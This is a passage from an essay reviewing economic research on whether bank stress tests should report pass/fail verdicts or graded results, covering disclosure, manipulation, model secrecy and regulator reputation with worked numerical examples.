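Disclosure can also hurt banks by preventing them from sharing risks. People can't insure against a loss once everyone knows who will suffer it, a problem economists call the Hirshleifer effect. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013; revised version published 2018) builds a model of stress tests around this problem.

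In their model, a bank needs a certain amount of cash, say $1 billion, to repay a debt or prevent a run. It can keep its assets and hope they turn out to be worth enough, or it can sell them. When buyers can't tell banks apart, they pay the average value of those banks' assets, so selling works as insurance. If one bank's assets are worth $0.8 billion and another's $1.4 billion, and nobody knows which is which, both can sell for $1.1 billion and be safe. If the tester publishes the values, the weaker bank can get only $0.8 billion, so the best policy in normal times is to disclose nothing.

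In bad times, the average is too low for this to work. Suppose three banks have assets worth $0.6 billion, $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion. Without disclosure, buyers would pay about $0.87 billion for each bank's assets, and no bank would have enough. With full disclosure, only the strongest bank would have enough. But if the tester fails the weakest bank and passes the other two, buyers pay $1 billion for each passing bank's assets, and both banks are safe. The tester has again passed as many weak banks as it can while keeping the average of the passing group high enough.

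Among weak banks, the least weak aren't always the best ones to pass. A bank whose assets are worth $0.9 billion on average might still reach $1 billion by itself nine times out of ten. Passing it uses up $0.1 billion of the stronger banks' surplus and removes a one-in-ten chance of failure. Passing a bank with assets worth $0.7 billion and no chance of recovering uses up $0.3 billion but prevents a certain failure. Per dollar of surplus, passing the second bank prevents more than three times as many failures on average. Goldstein and Leitner show that a simple cutoff is best only when the shocks that banks face meet certain conditions.

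All of this assumes that banks don't know their own values. A bank that knew its assets were worth $1.2 billion might refuse to sell them for $1 billion. To keep strong banks in the arrangement, the tester has to put them in a group with a higher average value, and the strongest banks need the highest average. Two results may then be too few, in which case the best test has several passing groups, each combining equally strong banks with some weak ones.

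The best way for the tester to fill these groups is to put the weakest of the banks it wants to save with the strongest banks, and the moderately weak ones with banks that are only just strong enough. This is because raising the average a group needs adds proportionally less to the shortfall of a very weak bank. If the required average rises from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, the shortfall of a bank worth $0.5 billion grows by 40%, from $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion, while that of a bank worth $0.9 billion triples, from $0.1 billion to $0.3 billion. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2022), in *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences*, found the same pattern in a general theory of persuasion. Their theory also covers the drawing of electoral districts, where a party can do best by combining its most extreme supporters with its most extreme opponents.

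Such a test would be hard for a supervisor to defend, because some weak banks would end up better off than stronger ones, and a bank might gain by throwing away some of its own assets. Goldstein and Leitner therefore also require that stronger banks do better and that the tester not use a lottery. Under these rules, the best test generally has two cutoffs, and so three grades, though in some circumstances full disclosure is best. Banks usually know much about their own condition, and in Europe they calculate their own test results, so the version with several grades is probably more realistic. That version supports coarse grades more than a pass/fail verdict.

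### Creditors who watch each other

A bank can also fail because its creditors expect each other to stop lending. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, give the most detailed argument for a pass/fail test in this situation. They measure a bank's strength on a scale where a bank below 0 fails whatever its creditors do and a bank above 1 always survives. A bank in between survives only if enough creditors lend. At a strength of 0.4, for example, more than 60% of them must lend.

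The tester assumes that creditors will run whenever a run is consistent with what they know. If it announces that a bank's strength is exactly 0.4, every creditor knows that the bank's survival depends on the other creditors staying, and knows that the others know it too. If each then expects the rest to run, running is the sensible choice, and the bank fails.

A simple pass can prevent this by grouping the bank with banks that can't fail. Creditors in the model also have some private information, so they interpret the pass differently. The most optimistic creditors think the bank is likely enough to be above 1 that they lend whatever anyone else does. Slightly less optimistic creditors realise this and expect enough lending to make it safe for them to lend too. The same reasoning applies to each less optimistic group in turn, until everyone lends. Each creditor can then predict that the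 others will lend, but can't tell whether they think the bank can't fail or are relying on each other.

The exact score would break this chain at its first step, because nobody could still believe that the bank was above 1. So in this model, the tester needs creditors to agree on what to do while still disagreeing about how strong the bank is.

Inostroza and Pavan show that two results are enough if a creditor who is more optimistic than another before the test always remains more optimistic after the announcement. Many standard models have this property. Without it, the tester can sometimes save more banks by announcing more than pass or fail. The worst-case assumption also matters, because a tester that could count on creditors to choose the better outcome could publish every bank's strength and recommend lending to all those that weren't doomed.

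Even when a pass/fail verdict is best, the tester may do better without a single pass mark. A tester that cares only about how often banks survive might pass some banks and fail slightly stronger ones, because gaps in the passing range make it harder for creditors to work out how strong a bank is. A single pass mark is more likely to be best if the tester cares more about saving strong banks than weak ones.

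*Persuasion in Global Games with Application to Stress Testing* (Pavan and Inostroza, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, uses the result to comment on the European tests. It begins with a remark that Piers Haben, a director at the European Banking Authority, made three days after the 2016 results, "We need to move away from simple pass/fail policies". The paper replies that simple pass/fail policies might be the best ones. This is a fair challenge to the idea that more detail always helps, but it isn't a defence of the 2014 test, because the tester in the model publishes only the verdict, whereas creditors in 2014 could also look up the score behind a pass.

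The conclusion also changes when there are only a few investors and each of them matters. *Persuading Large Investors* (Alonso and Zachariadis, 2021; journal version 2024) considers two large investors who have each done some research of their own and must both put in money to rescue a bank. Full disclosure is best if the regulator doesn't want private money to go into a truly bad bank, but it is never best if the regulator would rather have private investors rescue the bank whatever its condition. Unlike in the model with many small creditors, the best test rarely guarantees that both investors will act together, because each may still rely on its own research.

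### Several audiences

When different kinds of investors read the same result, a tester may want to give more detail about some banks than about others. Inostroza (2020), in *Persuading Multiple Audiences*, considers a bank with long-term investors, who care mainly about the quality of its assets, and short-term creditors, who care about whether it has the cash to repay them. Each group also has to consider what the other will do, because the long-term investors may lose everything if the creditors run, and the bank has more cash to survive a run if the long-term investors pay more for its assets.

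The best policy in this model starts with a review of the bank's assets. Banks above a certain quality all get the same passing grade, and the tester says nothing more about them. Banks below it get one of several failing grades. The tester then checks whether each failing bank has enough cash and publishes a second, pass/fail result.

Weak banks get more detailed grades because each improvement in a weak bank's reputation raises its chance of survival by more than the last. When investors think better of the bank's assets, they pay more for them, which makes the bank more likely to survive. That makes the assets worth more, so investors pay still more. Suppose the chance of survival is 10% for a bank that investors consider poor, 20% for one they consider mediocre and 40% for one they consider fair. If the tester gives a poor bank and a fair bank the same grade, investors treat both as mediocre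 and each has a 20% chance. If it grades them separately, their chances are 10% and 40%, an average of 25%.

Strong banks gain nothing from separate grades. They can already raise enough money to prevent a run, and more detail could only make it harder for them to share risks with each other.

The US test of 2009 looked a little like this. Supervisors reported one result for the nine banks that needed no more capital and a separate shortfall for each of the others, though they published projected losses for those nine too. Inostroza also finds that disclosure can do more harm than good unless the tester makes banks raise capital, as supervisors did in 2009.

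### Strong banks among the failures

In the models so far, the tester helps weak banks by letting some of them pass, but it can also help them by failing some strong banks. *The Design of Macroprudential Stress Tests* (Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz, 2023) studies tests that both inform investors and lead to capital requirements. If the tester can run only one test, the best scenario fails all the weak banks and some strong ones, so that failing carries less stigma. In the example with 100 banks, if a test failed all 55 weak banks and 10 sound ones, each failing bank would have about a 15% chance of being sound, instead of none.

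Under conditions that Orlov and colleagues consider natural, it works better for the tester to first make all banks raise capital as a precaution and then run a scenario that only weak banks fail. With more capital already in the system, the tester can be more honest about which banks are weak. Orlov and colleagues compare this sequence with what the United States did when it put capital into banks in 2008 under the Troubled Asset Relief Program and tested them the following year.

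*Design of Macro-prudential Stress Tests*, their 2017 version, links the format to systemic risk. In its model, when that risk is low, each bank's capital requirement should reflect everything the regulator knows about the bank. When the risk is high, the regulator should pool its information and avoid separating weak banks from strong ones. This partly conflicts with the European Banking Authority's reasons for dropping its pass mark. The authority also thought a graded result suited calm times, but it wanted a pass mark in a crisis to identify the weak banks.

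### Leaving work for the stock market

The format of a test can affect how much research investors do on their own. *Market Information in Banking Supervision* (Ding, Guembel and Ozanne, 2024) considers a supervisor who wants only good banks to get funding but has an imperfect test. After the result, a stock trader decides how much to spend on studying the bank. The trading moves the share price, and lenders use both the price and the test result to decide whether to fund the bank.

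A trader has little reason to study a bank that has failed a stress test, because the bank will probably get no funding and there isn't much money to be made from knowing more about it. A bank that has passed will probably get funding and grow, so a trader who discovers that it is a bad bank can profit by selling its shares. The stock market is therefore better at correcting mistaken passes than mistaken fails. Since the market will correct some of the mistaken passes, the supervisor should run a lenient test, which passes more bad banks but fails fewer good ones.

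The reason for leniency here differs from the one in the persuasion example. The supervisor doesn't want any weak bank to get funding, but it passes some because it expects share prices to expose many of them later.

In the model, splitting the pass into two levels is worse than giving moderate and stronger banks the same pass. Lenders would charge a bank with a moderate pass a high interest rate, which would leave less for its shareholders. Trading its shares would then be less profitable, so traders would do less research on these banks, which are the hardest to judge.

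The case for leniency weakens if lenders are much more cautious than the supervisor. The pass mark that gets banks funded may then already be so low that passing banks have to pay high interest rates, and a stricter test could encourage traders to do more research. Ding and colleagues also find that if the supervisor can close or fund banks itself at no cost, the best public test reveals nothing, because the supervisor can learn more from share prices when its announcements don't make traders' research redundant.

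In the United States, the Federal Reserve publishes so much about each bank that it may discourage some of this research. But the detailed results could also help traders see where to look, and the model doesn't show which effect is larger in practice.

### When banks can refuse the test

A tester that wants only to inform the public may still choose coarse grades if taking the test is voluntary. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) considers firms that know their own quality and decide whether to apply for a certificate. Applying takes time and effort. The certifier measures quality perfectly and chooses how much to publish to make the public's estimates as accurate as possible.

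Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applying costs a firm as much as losing 40 points of reputation. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 80 apply. A firm at 80 gets 40 by applying, which is its score minus the cost. It also gets 40 by not applying, because the public then assumes it is average among firms between 0 and 80. The public therefore learns the exact quality of the top fifth of firms, but learns only that the rest are no higher than 80.

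Now suppose the certifier only announces whether a firm is above 50. A firm with a pass is valued at 75, the average for firms between 50 and 100, and a firm without one is valued at 25. The 50-point difference exceeds the cost, so every firm above 50 applies. The public knows less about the best firms but can now tell the top half from the bottom half.

A third scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honors grading, does better than either. The certifier gives a plain pass to firms between 40 and 80 and publishes exact scores for those above 80.

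| What the certifier publishes | Firms that apply | Typical error in the public's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 28.9 points |
| Exact scores | Above 80 | 20.7 points |
| Pass or no pass | Above 50 | 14.4 points |
| Pass, or exact score above 80 | Above 40 | 10.3 points |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

"Coarse Grades" proves that when applying has a cost, publishing every applicant's exact score is never the best scheme. If the public starts with the same expectations about every firm, the best scheme is always either pass/fail or honors grading. Pass/fail tends to win when applying is expensive and high-quality firms are rare. If the public expects more of some firms than of others, several letter grades can be best, because a grade that would hurt a firm with a good reputation may still be worth having for one with a bad reputation.

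This is consistent with Blackwell, because exact scores still give the public more information about any fixed group of firms. But the format also affects which firms take the test, and the benefit of extra participants under pass/fail can outweigh the loss of detail.

Product labels fit the theory fairly well. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries gave exact scores or more than a few grades, while all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, but the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Five mandatory labels are too few to prove much, and governments may prefer detailed labels for other reasons.

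Large banks can't normally refuse a stress test, so this argument gives supervisors little reason to prefer a pass mark. Helaba's withdrawal from the 2011 European test was a rare exception. The argument could matter more for AI developers, who choose many of their own tests.

### What the models assume

Almost all of these models are about what the tester tells investors. A supervisor also uses the score to decide what a bank must do, and it has no reason to discard detail when making that decision. In Parlatore and Philippon (2022), *Designing Stress Scenarios*, the supervisor runs tests to learn about banks' risks and then sets capital requirements to cover the losses in an adverse scenario. A graded requirement makes sense here, whatever the supervisor publishes. In principle, the supervisor could announce only that a bank passed and still base its requirement on the exact score, but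 it would have to keep the requirement private too, or investors could infer the score from it.

The models of persuasion also assume that the tester can commit to a rule in advance. In the example with 100 banks, the tester wants every bank to get funding, so once it has seen the results, it has a reason to pass the remaining 25 weak banks too. If investors expect this, they learn nothing from a pass, their estimate stays at 45%, and they lend to no bank. The test works only if investors believe that the tester will fail those 25 banks.

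Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is realistic in some settings. US law requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that helps the defendant, and a school can adopt a coarse grading policy before it marks any exams. Supervisors can also write a rule into regulations, as the Federal Reserve did with the formula for the stress capital buffer. But the Federal Reserve's leniency towards Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in 2018 suggests that a pass mark alone doesn't constrain a tester very much.

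*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) presents a newer model in which the tester doesn't need to commit to a plan in advance, because it never has a reason to depart from it. The tester says nothing while people do what it wants, and releases some inconclusive public information if they start to lose confidence. The result is encouraging for a central bank managing a crisis day by day, but it doesn't transfer easily to a yearly test whose results come out on a fixed date.

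The tester also has to know how cautious investors are. The best test in the example makes each passing bank exactly 60% likely to be sound. If investors want 65%, they will lend to none of the 75 banks that pass, and the tester would have done better with full disclosure. The tester could leave a margin by passing only 69 banks, of which 24 are weak, but this would fail too if investors wanted 70%. Real investors also differ, as the bond fund and the insurer do, so no single verdict will suit all of them. Publishing the scores is much safer for a tester that doesn't know what its readers need.

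Finally, most of these models treat the underlying score as fixed and undistorted. But banks can change their balance sheets to look better in a test. Leitner and Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, weigh this gaming against the risk that keeping the regulator's model secret makes banks avoid useful investments for fear of failing. Zeng and Shapiro, in *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, show that banks' expectations of a soft or tough tester can be self-fulfilling. If a pass mark leads banks to distort their scores more or less than a graded result would, we can no longer use Blackwell's ordering to determine which format is more informative, because they would be reporting different scores.

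## When a pass mark invites manipulation and leniency

Both banks and testers can influence stress-test scores. A bank can rearrange its balance sheet before the test or dispute the result afterwards. The tester chooses the scenario and models and decides which exceptions to allow. How hard either tries to shift a score depends partly on the benefit of a slightly better score, which depends on whether the consequence is all-or-nothing or graded.

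### What a tenth of a point is worth

Suppose three banks each have $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and plan to pay shareholders $4 billion. With a pass mark of 4.5% for the capital ratio, the tester blocks the whole payout of any bank that falls short. Under a formula like the stress capital buffer, a bank that reduces the projected fall in its capital ratio by 0.1 percentage points lowers its required capital by 0.1% of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, provided the buffer stays above its floor.

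| Bank's lowest ratio in the test | Value of another 0.1 points with a pass mark | Value of another 0.1 points under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | Nothing | $0.5 billion |
| 4.4% | $4 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 6.0% | Nothing | $0.5 billion |

These amounts are capital, not profits. A blocked payout stays in the bank and still belongs to the shareholders, and a lower requirement only frees capital that the bank already has. If getting the money a year earlier is worth 10% of its value to shareholders, the bank at 4.4% would spend up to $400 million to gain its 0.1 points, and a bank under the formula would spend up to $50 million.

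A pass mark concentrates the incentive to manipulate results on the few banks near the line, while a formula spreads it over every bank above the floor. Neither approach necessarily creates a larger total incentive. One bank at 4.4% with a pass mark has as much at stake as eight banks under the formula. But with a pass mark, the supervisor knows roughly where to look for manipulation instead of having to watch every bank.

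Two things can shrink the $4 billion. One is the second chance the Federal Reserve gave banks in CCAR. The bank at 4.4% could pass by cutting its payout by $0.5 billion, so another 0.1 points was worth only $0.5 billion, the same as under the formula.

The other is uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects to score 4.4% but could be wrong by up to one point in either direction, with every result in that range equally likely. Another 0.1 points then raises its chance of passing by only 5 percentage points, which is worth $0.2 billion on average. The same improvement is worth about as much to any bank that expects a score between 3.5% and 5.5%. Uncertainty therefore weakens the incentive to improve a score but spreads it across more banks. If the tester publishes its model, banks can predict their scores, and those just below the line can again gain the full $4 billion from a small improvement.

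### Reacting less to a score that banks can change

When a decision depends heavily on a score, people try harder to improve the score, and it becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to measure. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how strongly a decision-maker should react to such a score. Its examples include credit scores and search rankings, but the reasoning also applies to capital requirements.

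In their model, people differ in their true quality and in their talent for gaming, and the decision-maker sees only a score:

Score = true quality + manipulability × sensitivity × gaming talent

Sensitivity is how much the decision changes when the score rises by one point. Manipulability is how easy the score is to shift in general. If everyone were equally good at gaming the score, the decision-maker could subtract the same amount from every score and lose no information. But when that skill varies, a high score could come from a strong bank or from one that is good at gaming it, and a more sensitive rule makes it harder to tell which.

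In Frankel and Kartik's example, manipulability is 1, and gaming talent varies as much as true quality but is unrelated to it. Their formula gives the errors below if the decision-maker corrects for the average amount of gaming.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assume that nobody games | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keep adjusting the rule until it fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
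| Best rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A decision-maker who takes the scores at face value does no better here than one who ignores them. Adjusting the rule repeatedly helps a lot, but the resulting sensitivity of 0.68 is still too high. At that level, the decision-maker is making the best use of the scores it receives, so reacting slightly less to them would barely worsen its decisions. It would also lead people to game the scores less, which would make all the scores more reliable.

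This rule is hard to stick to. Once people have responded to a sensitivity of 0.59, their scores are more reliable and would justify a sensitivity of 0.74, so the decision-maker is always tempted to react more strongly than it promised.

Above its floor, the stress capital buffer rises by 0.1 percentage points for each 0.1 points of projected losses, a sensitivity of 1. If the sensitivity were 0.6, a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets that cut its projected losses by 0.1 points would lower its required capital by $0.3 billion instead of $0.5 billion. But the buffers of risky and safe banks would also differ less. The Federal Reserve's plan to average two years of results doesn't reduce the incentive to game the test in the same way, because an improvement in one test will count half as much but for twice as long.

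Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that are equally sensitive at every score. A pass mark is insensitive at most scores and extremely sensitive at one, so we can't use their result to judge whether a formula is better than a pass mark. They also treat every improvement in the score as gaming. But when European banks raised about €50 billion before the 2011 deadline, they became safer, so the strong incentive to pass was useful. The case for a less sensitive rule is strongest when looking safer costs a bank less than becoming safer.

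A supervisor could make its own formula less sensitive, but it can't control how investors react to a published ratio, so banks would still want to impress them. Frankel and Kartik point out that in a competitive market, anyone who deliberately underuses information loses out to competitors who don't.

### Putting the pass mark above the real standard

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) look for the best test when the test taker can fake the input at a cost. One of their examples is a bank that hides assets or misreports its holdings in a stress test. In the main version of their model, nobody can see the faking, and bigger lies cost more.

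Suppose a supervisor wants to approve every bank with a true ratio of at least 4.5%. Approval is worth $4 billion to a bank, and each 0.1 percentage points of faking costs it $0.4 billion in fees, distorted investments and the risk of punishment. A bank will therefore fake up to one percentage point. If the supervisor sets the pass mark at 4.5%, banks with true ratios as low as 3.5% will pass.

If the pass mark is 5.5%, a bank with a true ratio of 4.5% can just afford to inflate its reported ratio enough to pass. A bank at 4.4% would have to spend $4.4 billion to gain $4 billion, so it doesn't try. The test therefore passes every bank that deserves to pass and no others.

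The supervisor makes no mistakes in this example, but only because sound banks cheat too. A bank with a true ratio of 5% has to waste $2 billion to get the approval it deserves. The supervisor also needs to know what faking costs, because a weak bank that finds a cheaper method can pass again. The European pass mark of 2014 was also one percentage point above the legal minimum of 4.5%, though supervisors didn't necessarily choose it with faking in mind.

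When faking is easier, some weak banks can pass even at the highest possible pass mark. The best test then gives some weak banks a chance of passing honestly, so that they have less reason to cheat. If faking is easier still, the test must also fail some sound banks at random. When faking is effortless, the supervisor can't learn anything from any test.

In all these cases, as in the persuasion example, the tester needs only two results because the decision is whether to approve or reject. A graded verdict would not help deter hidden faking.

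### When a third result helps

The answer changes if the people using the results can see how many are fake, even if they can't tell which ones. Suppose a bank wants investors to fund 100 loan portfolios, of which 45 are sound and 55 are weak. As in the earlier example with 100 banks, investors gain $2 million from each sound one and lose $3 million on each weak one. Disguising a weak portfolio as a sound one costs the bank nothing.

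When a pass/fail test is accurate except for the bank's faking, the bank disguises 30 weak portfolios so that they pass. Investors know this but still fund all 75 that pass, because they just break even by doing so. The test is therefore worthless to them.

Now suppose the tester uses three results. Of the sound portfolios, 30 get a high pass and 15, chosen at random, get a low pass. Of the weak ones, 10, also chosen at random, get a low pass and 45 fail. Investors fund both groups of passes, since they break even on the low passes.

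| Test | Weak portfolios disguised | Portfolios funded | Investors' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 30 | 75 | $0 |
| Three results, bank is honest | 0 | 55 | $60 million |
| Three results, bank cheats | 30 | 50 | $0 |

If the bank disguises even one portfolio, the group with low passes becomes slightly worse on average, and investors stop funding it. If the bank disguises 30, about 20 of them still get a high pass, and investors fund only those and the 30 sound ones. That makes 50, fewer than the 55 that an honest bank gets, so the bank prefers to be honest even though cheating is free.

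A graded result works here because investors reject the lowest passes as soon as the bank starts to cheat, so the bank loses something immediately. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that, when every case is either sound or weak, the best test has a single fail and a range of passes. As the bank fakes more, investors reject higher passes too. Such a test gives investors at least half of what they would gain from full information, even if faking is free.

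This is one of the clearer theoretical arguments for grading, but it depends on whether investors can see how much a bank is faking. Detailed disclosure could help analysts spot an unusual hedge or a sudden change in a portfolio before a test. If supervisors discover such a trick only years later, the version of the model in which faking is hidden fits better.

Manipulation can also limit how much a tester learns from repeated tests. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer with an employee on probation who may be good or bad. A bad employee can pay to imitate a good one after seeing which test the employer has chosen. To keep cheating unprofitable, the employer has to limit how intensively it tests. If it can't commit to future tests, it usually uses tests that can produce only passes, which lead to hiring, or only failures, which lead to firing. Probation continues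 until one of these results arrives. An employer that can commit uses the same test throughout. Bank supervisors mostly run tests on a fixed calendar, so the model fits them loosely, but it shows another way the threat of cheating can lead to simple results.

### Keeping the model secret

A tester can also make gaming harder by hiding how it calculates the score. Leitner and Williams consider a bank that chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, but the regulator has only a rough estimate from its model. A bank with the risky asset passes if the estimate is high enough. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and suffers a penalty, such as a fall in its share price.

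Suppose a bank that holds a risky asset would gain $80 million if it passes the stress test and lose $120 million if it fails. If it doesn't know the regulator's estimate, it buys the asset only if it has at least a 60% chance of passing. The regulator wants banks to buy good and middling assets but not bad ones.

| Quality of the asset | Chance of passing a hard test | Chance of passing an easier test |
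|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 95% |
| Middling | 50% | 65% |
| Bad | 20% | 35% |

If the regulator reveals its estimates before a hard test, the bank buys any asset that it knows will pass, including the 20% of bad assets that the model overrates. If the regulator keeps the estimates secret, the bank avoids every bad asset, because a 20% chance of passing is too low. But it also avoids middling assets, which is the drawback of secrecy that banks complain about.

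The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. The bank then buys middling assets, since they have a 65% chance of passing, and still avoids bad ones. Leitner and Williams prove that a secret test is always better than a fully revealed one if the regulator can choose the pass mark freely.

An easier test is a substitute for disclosing the regulator's models, so a low pass mark isn't necessarily a sign of weakness. Daniel Tarullo suggested in 2017 that the Federal Reserve would have to raise capital requirements materially if it published its models. Leitner and Williams think this is only partly right. If failing does banks very little harm, a secret test needs a very high pass mark to deter them from buying bad assets, and the best mark for a revealed test can be lower.

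Partial disclosure is sometimes better than complete secrecy. The regulator could tell a bank when the regulatory model rates an asset very highly and otherwise say nothing. A bank that hears nothing becomes more cautious, but a bank that learns of a high rating will buy the asset regardless of what it knows about the risks. This trade-off can be worthwhile when banks have a strong appetite for risk.

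The case for secrecy is weaker when the regulator has to use one pass mark for very different banks, and if they differ enough, full disclosure can be better. A bank that would lose only $20 million by failing will buy an asset that gives it just a 20% chance of passing, so it would buy bad assets even if it faced the hard test. A bank that would lose $720 million needs a 90% chance, so it would avoid middling assets even if it faced the easy test.

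Leitner and Williams don't model a graded consequence, but using a formula to set each bank's buffer would probably weaken both effects of keeping the regulator's model secret. An unlucky estimate would raise a bank's buffer a little rather than make it fail, so the bank would have less reason to avoid both useful and bad loans. Secrecy would still stop banks from profiting by finding the particular assets that the model overrates, as they could if it were published. Banks would know that a macro hedge helps even without seeing the model, because they can see the scenario's general shape in advance.

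### Testers with a reputation to manage

In Leitner and Williams's model, the regulator sometimes has to fail a bank whose asset it would rather approve, because the threat of failure keeps other banks cautious. A real regulator may pass such a bank anyway. It also has to consider how its decision will affect what people expect it to do next time.

Shapiro and Skeie (2013), in *Information Management in Banking Crises*, study a regulator watched by both depositors and banks. Depositors will run if they think the regulator can't afford to rescue a failing bank, but banks will take more risk if they think it can. Only the regulator knows how much a rescue would cost, so the others have to guess from how it treats the first bank in trouble.

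Suppose a weak bank would make $10 million in good times if it were prudent and $15 million if it gambled. Any regulator would rescue the bank if it had been prudent, but only a regulator with cheap access to money would rescue it if it had gambled. The bank will gamble if it thinks its regulator is more than two-thirds likely to have such access.

A regulator that can easily afford rescues may therefore leave the first weak bank alone, so that other banks don't become too confident. One that can barely afford them may rescue the first bank to reassure depositors. Each regulator imitates the other by doing something it would otherwise avoid. Shapiro and Skeie compare the rescue meant to reassure depositors to Ireland's guarantee of its banks, which the country was too small to honour without outside help.

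They also find that regulators prefer to run informative stress tests when people are already worried. In good times, a regulator that can't easily afford rescues would rather keep weak banks hidden. In bad times, depositors might run even from sound banks, and a credible test can save those banks. A regulator's willingness to publish clear results may therefore depend more on market conditions than on its principles.

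Zeng and Shapiro focus on how a test affects lending in calmer times. In their model, failing a bank means ordering it to raise capital. A lenient regulator passes every bank, a strict one fails every bank, and a strategic one does what it thinks is best for society. Banks don't know which kind they face. After an initial test, a bank chooses between making a risky loan and buying a safe asset, and then the regulator tests it again.

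If society would benefit a lot from more risky lending, the strategic regulator may pass a bank that should fail, so that banks expect leniency and lend more. If risky lending does more harm than good, the regulator may fail a bank that should pass. Between these extremes, or if the regulator cares little about the future, it judges the bank on its merits.

Banks' expectations can make this worse. Suppose half of all risky loans are good, and banks think the regulator has a 20% chance of being lenient, a 20% chance of being strict and a 60% chance of being strategic. If they expect a strategic regulator to judge honestly, a pass raises their estimate that the regulator is lenient from 20% to 40%, ignoring the chance that a bank defaults between the tests. If they expect a strategic regulator to fail everyone, a pass will convince them that the regulator is lenient, and they will take more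 risk. A strategic regulator then has a good reason to fail everyone, as banks expected.

The reverse can also happen. If banks expect a strategic regulator to pass everyone, failing even one bank convinces them that the regulator is strict, and they stop making risky loans. A regulator that wants more lending therefore avoids failing any bank. Zeng and Shapiro show that when honest judgement is also a stable outcome, society is better off with it than with the soft or tough outcome. Tests are also less informative when new capital is scarce, because failing a weak bank does little good if it can't raise the money.

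Zeng and Shapiro suggest that the 2016 European test may have been lenient in this way, partly because it singled out only Monte dei Paschi, which was already known to be in trouble. But a supervisor can stop announcing failures and still make banks hold more capital, so dropping the published verdict isn't leniency as their model defines it.

Their more telling example comes from the Financial Times, which reported that Deutsche Bank received an exception to the rules of the 2016 test that made its capital ratio look higher. If so, the bank and its supervisors thought a higher ratio was worth an exception even though the test had no pass mark.

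It is hard to establish how much reputation matters to real regulators. In a discussion of Zeng and Shapiro's paper, Itay Goldstein, who developed the risk-sharing model with Leitner, said that reputation "probably" plays an important role in stress tests.

### One failure or many decimals

These models of reputation use pass/fail decisions, but we can extend the reasoning to graded results. A single failure is public, so everyone can learn something about the tester from it. They would learn almost nothing from seeing one bank's ratio lowered from 7.3% to 7.2%, because the change could easily come from the model or the bank's accounts. A tester that wanted to look tough or soft through graded results would have to shift many of them. A pass mark therefore gives the tester a stronger reputational motive both to fail one bank as an example and to spare one to avoid an alarming headline.

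The consequences of reporting honestly also become much worse just below the pass mark. A tester that reports 4.4% when the pass mark is 4.5% may have to deal with falling share prices, angry politicians and perhaps a run. If its estimate could be wrong by half a percentage point, it can tell itself that rounding up is reasonable. It gains much less from raising a score by 0.1 percentage points when results are graded.

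But small favours can add up under a formula. Suppose a tester can raise any bank's score by 0.1 points without anyone noticing. With a pass mark, this helps only the bank at 4.4%, which can then pay out $4 billion. With a formula, it could help 20 banks of the same size that are above the floor, lowering their combined required capital by $10 billion.

Softening the scenario has a similar effect. If a slightly milder recession raises every score by 0.1 points, the consequence changes only for banks just below the line under a pass mark, but for every bank above the floor under a formula. So a pass mark makes a tester more likely to be lenient towards a particular bank, although general leniency has greater consequences under a formula.

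Grading doesn't remove the temptation to be lenient either. Zeng and Shapiro cite research by Agarwal and colleagues on US bank ratings, which are graded and confidential. State regulators were concerned about the local economy, so they gave banks better ratings than federal regulators did, and more banks failed as a result.

### Does a clear line protect the tester?

There is a good argument that a pass mark reduces pressure on the tester. If everyone knows in advance that 4.5% is a pass, the tester can tell a bank at 4.4% that the rules require a fail, and a bank at 6% has no reason to ask for leniency. A supervisor who sets each bank's requirement by judgement can't point to a fixed rule, so every bank can ask for a slightly lower requirement.

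Zeng and Shapiro's model supports part of this argument. If the regulator in the model can commit in advance to how it will use its information, the self-fulfilling outcomes disappear. The regulator may still choose a soft or tough policy to influence lending, but banks' expectations can no longer force that choice. Zeng and Shapiro doubt that commitment is easy in practice, because regulators and the pressures on them change.

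A pass mark protects the tester only if the tester sets it before knowing the scores and has no verdict between pass and fail to fall back on. The Federal Reserve fell back on such a verdict in 2018, when it gave conditional approvals. The tester also has to calculate the score in a way that leaves little room for argument. Otherwise banks will argue about the inputs, such as which losses to count or which definition of capital to use, and a bank that is 0.1 points short needs to win only one of these arguments to pass.

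A formula can also protect the tester, because it leaves no more room for discretion than a pass mark does. Under the stress capital buffer, a supervisor can tell a bank that its projected loss produces a buffer of 4.0% and that the rules don't allow 3.9%. The argument for a clear line is an argument for fixed rules over case-by-case judgement, and it counts against Pillar 2 guidance more than against the US formula. Under a formula, more banks have a reason to complain, but each has less to gain from an exception than the few banks that would seek one under a pass mark.

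Both kinds of rule also depend on outsiders being able to check the score. If the tester keeps its model secret to prevent gaming, banks can't easily find out which assets the model overrates, but investors and legislators also can't easily find out whether the tester changed an assumption to help a bank pass. The tester could reduce this problem without showing banks how to game the test by letting independent reviewers examine the model in confidence.

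## What data on banks and markets show about the two formats

If a stress test gives investors new information, bank share prices should move when the tester publishes the results. Most of the evidence on what people learn from the two formats comes from these price movements. The evidence on manipulation comes from banks' loss models and balance sheets around the time of a test.

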